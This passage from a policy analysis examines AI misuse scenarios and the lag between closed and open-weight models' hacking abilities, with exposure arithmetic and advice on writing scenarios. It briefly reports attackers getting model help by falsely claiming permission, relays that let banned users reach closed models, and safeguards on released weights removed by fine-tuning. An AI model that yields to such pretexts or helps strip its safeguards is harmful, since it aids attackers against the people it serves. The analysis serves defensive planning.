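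But states also attack people. The Russian and Chinese groups carried out some of the most serious espionage in the record. Scenarios that treated states as a source of danger were right about this, which a reader who looks only at failed regulation will miss.

The charge is also unfair to Kokotajlo, to Duettmann and colleagues, and to the designers of the role-play games, because states in their scenarios had little success at preventing harm. It fits proposals such as Bostrom's better, because they relied on states becoming far more effective than they have been.

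### States were late but strong

Governments had a large effect when their target could not ignore them, as with the June order and the chip controls. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains behind two hacking tools that a contractor had built for clients including China's security ministry and army. Lee reports that the group had operated since 2018. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Mancini's article *Google* (The Hill, 2026).

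On this view, the scenarios correctly identified who had power but were wrong about when they would use it. That would be reassuring, because governments could do better just by acting faster.

Speed would not have been enough, however, because even China's quick rules did not restrict the foreign release of weights. States had strong control over companies with offices, customers and suppliers, but much less control over published files. Strong action could also do harm, as when the June order hurt defenders too. "Late but strong" is a good description of state control over chips and closed models, but not over copies of weights.

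### Companies decided most outcomes

Every case in the table began with a company that trained a model. Companies decided what to leave out of their training data, whether to publish weights, how strict Grok's filters would be, and how well to isolate their tests. Companies also made many of the fastest corrections. X limited Grok after ten days, and OpenAI and Anthropic closed attackers' accounts without waiting for a court.

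The attack record strengthens this reading, because the best-documented attackers used services that a company could monitor and switch off. But the companies often used that power poorly. Cisco Talos found that attackers could usually get help by claiming to have permission, and one ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

If companies decided most outcomes, the scenarios focused on the right actors. They were less accurate about which company decisions would matter, since much of the recorded harm came from ordinary choices about filters, accounts and test environments.

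A single company often had less freedom than this suggests. A company that kept its own weights private could not stop a rival from publishing. Customers, investors and governments also rewarded particular choices, and in 2025 the US government encouraged open weights. Together, companies could have prevented most of these outcomes, but they had no reliable way to coordinate. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues describes the same difficulty, but it covers safety during development rather than decisions about release.

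### Intermediaries were the missing actor

Hosting sites, payment companies and suppliers of computing power had almost no role in the scenarios, yet they affected most of the cases. Hugging Face and Ollama influenced which altered models people used, and payment companies changed what Civitai would host.

Closed models have intermediaries too. Some software pools accounts and relays requests, which lets banned or anonymous users reach Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that AI providers look for the network traffic these relays produce. This would disrupt many of a relay's users at once, whereas closing accounts one at a time leaves the relay working.

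More recent work has begun to include distributors. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by distributors, developers and governments might contribute to an attack.

This reading is the most useful correction to the scenarios, but it explains fewer outcomes than the one about companies. Apart from X, intermediaries played little part in the Grok affair, and they played no part in causing the laboratory break-ins. They have little effect on determined criminals, who can keep their own copies or find another host.

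They also seldom acted on their own initiative. Civitai gave in to payment companies, and Hugging Face removed some models only after hearing from journalists. An intermediary's power depended heavily on who pressured it. A scenario that includes a hosting site but omits its bank, its regulator and the press would still mispredict the site's behavior.

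## How planners can model the spread of capability

A scenario can include the right actors and still be wrong about timing. Planners can check the timing with simple arithmetic. They need to estimate how long a dangerous ability stays exclusive to closed models, how long defenders need to prepare, how quickly a government acts, and how many people can use the ability once it is public. Researchers have measured the first of these, the capability lag, several times. The other inputs below are illustrative, so the results can help planners compare plans but not predict attacks.

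### Lag and preparation time

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability, such as building complete attacks on widely used software. An open-weight model gains the same ability after a lag, L. Defenders start work when the closed model appears, and they need a time, D, to make the ability much less harmful. In between, there may be a period when anyone can use the ability but defenders are not ready:

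exposure = D − L, or zero if L is longer than D

If defenders need 12 months and the lag is 6 months, the exposure lasts 6 months. If they can start a month before the closed model's launch, the exposure falls to 5 months.

This calculation leaves out people who misuse the closed model itself, as most attackers in the well-documented cases did. For them the lag is effectively zero, so the calculation applies to harmful uses that a closed model's safeguards would have stopped.

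### Measuring the lag

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed models in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

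AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security, with five attempts at each task. The tasks covered four levels of difficulty, from technical beginner to expert. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model at the time, so V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on this test. The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, better than V4-Pro, the runner-up.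 AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such tests and the simulated networks have no active defenders.

Epoch AI's index of hacking ability gives a similar result for the next model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in October. Counting from late August, when Z.ai was due to publish the weights, would shorten the lag by about a month and a half. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

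Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed models in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025, while the lag AISI measured in hacking shrank. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which no closed model had been significantly better. This rule favors open-weight models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag in the same data was six months.

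How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on when the lag is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. An ability that closed models gained just after reaching Kimi's level would still have been missing from open-weight models about three months later.

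| What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|
| Hacking, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months a month later |
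| General ability, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | Almost 6 months at release |

Most of these figures probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models to themselves, so an ability may exist for months before the public release from which the lag is counted.

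Planners should also consider who can run the model. GLM-5.2 needs expensive servers, but according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A scenario about hobbyists may therefore need a lag of up to 12 months, while one about criminal groups with rented servers needs a shorter lag. Price also matters. At the developers' own prices, each of AISI's long network runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

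### What defenders do with the time

If defenders need 12 months, AISI's range of four to seven months for the lag leaves them exposed for five to eight months. The 2025 lag of six to ten months would have left them exposed for two to six. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which added half a month to the lag and, if defenders used the time, cut their exposure by the same amount.

The 12 months are a guess, and the true figure will differ between a large bank and a small town's water utility. Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that participants used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Finding flaws is only part of the work, because someone then has to repair each one and users have to install the repair.

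Repairs can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the "patch gap", the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 identified flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. It built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A program that finds flaws faster can therefore increase the danger for a while, unless updates also reach users faster. For planning, D ends when most users have the repair, not when the developer has written it.

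### Government action within the lag

A government can influence an open-weight release only during the lag, for instance by persuading the developer to keep the weights private. The simplest way to model its speed is to assume a constant rate, which means that a government that has not yet acted is equally likely to act in any coming month. If it takes T months on average, its chance of acting within the lag is:

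1 − e^(−L/T), where e is about 2.718

If the lag is six months, a process that takes 24 months on average has a 22 percent chance of acting in time, while one that takes three months on average has an 86 percent chance.

| Lag | Exposure if D is 12 months | Chance of acting in time, 24-month average | Chance of acting in time, 3-month average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 months | 8% | 49% |
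| 4 months | 8 months | 15% | 74% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 22% | 86% |
| 7 months | 5 months | 25% | 90% |
| 10 months | 2 months | 34% | 96% |

A constant rate overstates how quickly legislatures can act. A bill has to go through drafting, committees and votes, and the EU needed more than three years to adopt the AI Act. If a law takes at least a year, it has no chance of arriving within six months, but the constant rate gives it a 22 percent chance. Executive officials often do nothing until an incident alarms them, then act within days. For an agency like that, a planner should ask whether a warning is likely to come before the model weights become available.

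A timely order also fails if it does not bind the developer who publishes first. If the fast agency has authority over only one in four of the developers who might publish first, its chance of success falls from 86 percent to 22 percent, the same as that of a slow process with authority over all of them. Acting faster would do little to solve this problem for American officials facing Chinese developers.

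### Many users

Once an ability is public, the risk of an attack depends partly on how many people can use it, as in Bostrom's example of cheap nuclear weapons. If each of N users has an independent 0.1 percent chance (p) of attempting an attack in a given year, the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives a 1 percent chance of at least one attempt with 10 users, 63 percent with 1,000, and near certainty with 10,000.

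For large groups, the expected number of attempts is more informative than the chance of at least one. Ten thousand users would make about 6.7 attempts during eight months of exposure and 4.2 during five months. The chance of at least one attempt is above 98 percent in both cases, so a planner who looked only at that figure would see almost no benefit from three extra months of preparation.

The formula assumes that users decide independently, which is unrealistic. They read the same forums and copy one another's methods, and many get their altered models from the same few repackagers. Suppose that in one year out of ten someone publishes an easy attack tool, which gives every user a 1 percent chance of trying it, and that in other years nobody tries anything. The average chance per person is still 0.1 percent a year. But with 10,000 users, the chance of at least one attempt in a given year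 is about 10 percent instead of nearly 100 percent, and about 100 people try in a year when a tool is published.

Attacks arrive steadily, at about ten a year in this example, if users act independently. When users copy one another, the yearly average is the same, but attacks come in surges separated by long quiet periods. A response team that can handle ten incidents a year may be unable to handle 100 in a month. Defenders could prevent most of a surge by removing the shared tool early.

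Many attempts will also fail, because most people who try will lack skill or patience. If there is evidence for a success rate, a planner can multiply the number of attempts by it to estimate how many will succeed.

### Why the first developer stays ahead

Other developers lag behind the leaders because the leaders spend much more and keep improving. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* how capabilities can spread while the same developers stay ahead.

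In their model, a developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware turns the money into an amount of computing, b = f_h(i), and algorithms turn the computing into performance, p = f_a(b). Together, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve with time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. This has two consequences:

- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it.
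- The performance effect: a given budget buys more performance each year, including for the people with the largest budgets.

Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But by the time an individual could afford that classifier, the largest companies were building far better ones. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect that large investors will usually discover dangerous abilities first, followed by smaller companies and then individuals.

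The leaders' advantage can shrink when extra spending stops improving results. Handwriting recognition reached 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and could barely improve after that, so everyone else could catch up. The advantage can also grow, because leaders have raised their spending faster than others and publish less about their methods. Access to hardware is also very unequal. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

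Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says closed laboratories may also gain an advantage by training directly on user feedback. A company sees how people use its own service but learns little from copies of its model running on other people's machines. If this kind of training proves important, open models could fall further behind.

The leaders' advantage helps defenders, who can use the strongest models to find flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. Defense may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

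### Cheaper hardware and distributed training

Falling costs alone would spread abilities much more slowly than the measured lags suggest. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that computing power per dollar doubled every two years and that image-recognition algorithms halved their computing needs every nine months. If both rates applied to language models, the cost of a given ability would halve about every six and a half months. A group with $1 million would then wait about 3.6 years to train the equivalent of a $100 million model. If hardware improved twice as fast, the wait would still be 2.8 years.

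The lag is a matter of months because well-funded companies train comparable models and publish the weights. Cheaper hardware lets more such companies catch up sooner and lets more people run the models they publish. But if those companies all stopped publishing weights, people without large budgets might have to wait years for the next dangerous ability, unless someone leaked or stole the weights.

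Distributed training could shorten that wait. In an ordinary data center, thousands of chips exchange results after almost every step, which requires extremely fast connections. In distributed training, each site works alone for many steps and then sends the others a summary of what changed. Volunteers could in principle pool their computers over the internet, and a company could combine several small data centers.

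DeepSeek's base model for R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. If a home graphics card performs 50 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 cards would need 76 days to match that. In practice it would take far longer, because a model of that size does not fit in one card's memory and home connections are thousands of times slower than those in a data center. For now, volunteers have little reason to try, since they can download a better model for free. Training on scattered hardware would matter more to a developer that cannot get enough chips in one place, and to governments whose controls depend on finding large clusters.

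### Limiting spread or preparing for it

A government that wants less exposure can try to lengthen L or shorten D. People who favor lengthening L often model their approach on nuclear nonproliferation. They think rival powers should deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI, while all of them keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This requires controlling advanced chips and protecting model weights well.

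The argument is strongest where defense is very slow. If an AI model made it much easier to produce a new disease, and vaccines and other protections took five years, a six-month lag would leave people exposed for four and a half years. Extending the lag to a year would hardly help, so a government would want to prevent publication altogether. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments watch for such abilities and prepare ways to restrict them.

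*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers" instead, which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes such a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability. This is the same lag, but Toner treats it mainly as time to adapt, rather than something governments should extend indefinitely.

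*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling the development and diffusion of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability at a given level of diffusion. By that definition, a town that keeps offline backups has adapted to AI-assisted ransomware even if every criminal has the model.

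An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University questions the nuclear comparison. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are a comparable bottleneck for AI, but only for training a leading model and running it on a large scale. Copying finished weights requires no scarce resource, so the comparison is reasonable only until a model's weights are published.

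Restrictions can also slow defenders. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders gain more from wide access because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have tools like Mythos, and that critics replied that the model's safeguards would be harder to enforce once people could download it.

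GLM-5.3 let both sides test their predictions. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls writing, more than a month after the weights came out, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, followed, along with more reported hacks. Lambert largely kept the original view but grew nervous about it, and admitted that "fine" might be too mild a word for a period of expensive, disruptive repairs.

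Two months are too short to settle the question. The disclosures could mean that attackers were finding more flaws, that defenders were, or both. Public infrastructure had not collapsed by the end of October, which counts against the most dramatic warnings. But the strain on emergency teams was already a reason for concern.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones. The proposal aims to make published models less dangerous, without directly changing L or D. It depends on methods such as filtering training data, which have worked better for biology than for hacking. It also depends on users choosing the safer models, but people who want to cause harm will choose whichever model helps them most.

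In the simple model, a month of delay and a month of faster preparation reduce exposure equally. Over several years, preparation is usually more useful because quick software updates and good backups help against every later model, whereas a government has to secure a new delay for each release. Delay helps more where preparation is hopeless or has barely begun, but it doesn't help if defenders put off their work until the weights appear. A sensible plan for hacking threats would therefore focus mostly on preparation and use short delays to protect the most important systems, while a plan for biological threats would put more effort into keeping certain knowledge out of published models.

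### Rules for writing scenarios

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats diffusion more carefully than most scenario work. Its scenarios differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. It contains five scenarios with two endings each and lists the assumptions behind them.

In the ending called "Decentralised mayhem", a company named FrontierAI builds a reliable AI agent in 2027. Four months later its rival OmniAI has an open-weight model that is nearly as good. OmniAI publishes the weights with safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning, but withholds the software that turns the model into an agent. Volunteers write their own version, and by December a research collective has broken the safeguards without damaging the model. Criminals then overwhelm small companies and local governments.

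Writers should date every stage this way. The four-month lag lets readers calculate how much time defenders had, and it is close to what AISI later measured. The story also needs a date for when small companies could have been ready. It says only that few people took OmniAI's warnings seriously, so readers cannot tell whether a longer lag would have saved anyone.

**Planners can name who carries out each step.** The research collective is an improvement on GO-Science's "Open Frontier", which doesn't specify who removes the safeguards. But the altered models then simply "begin circulating online". A writer who had to name the hosting site, the people repackaging the model and the companies they pay would find several places where someone could intervene. Explaining why the collective publishes its method would also help, since persuading researchers requires a different plan from arresting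 criminals.

A scenario is more useful to planners when its endings depend on a decision. The alternative ending, "A bright winter", is much happier because FrontierAI's training run disappoints, which no official can choose. A better pair of endings would have the run succeed in both and vary what people do next. For example, OmniAI might give defenders six months of access before publishing, or cities might act on its warning. If the outcome is the same either way, the writer learns that the decision matters less than it seemed.

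Scenarios need to account for how long governments take to act and for the limits of their authority. In "Decentralised mayhem", the United States, the EU and China pass matching laws by mid-2028, about half a year after the breach. The laws ban publishing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is extremely fast for a legislature, and the ban, like SB 1047, would not cover efficient models such as R1. A writer could rerun the scenario with the laws passing two years later, or without China adopting them.

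A scenario should also include the number of users and whether they act together. The Centre for Future Generations describes both professional groups and lone attackers. Planners could build on this by testing a response team against ten separate incidents in a year and against 100 in one month.

Each set should contain at least one future in which the lag changes sharply. A theft of weights could cut it to a few weeks, or it could grow to several years if Chinese developers stop publishing. Otherwise every plan in the set will depend on the lag that existed when it was written.

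Finally, writers should say what would make them abandon a scenario. "Decentralised mayhem" belongs to a scenario in which progress has flattened by late 2026, before FrontierAI's surprise. Progress did not flatten; Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's general index in November. Because the Centre for Future Generations stated its assumptions, a planner can drop the assumed plateau and still apply the sequence of release, alteration and attack to a world where closed models keep improving.
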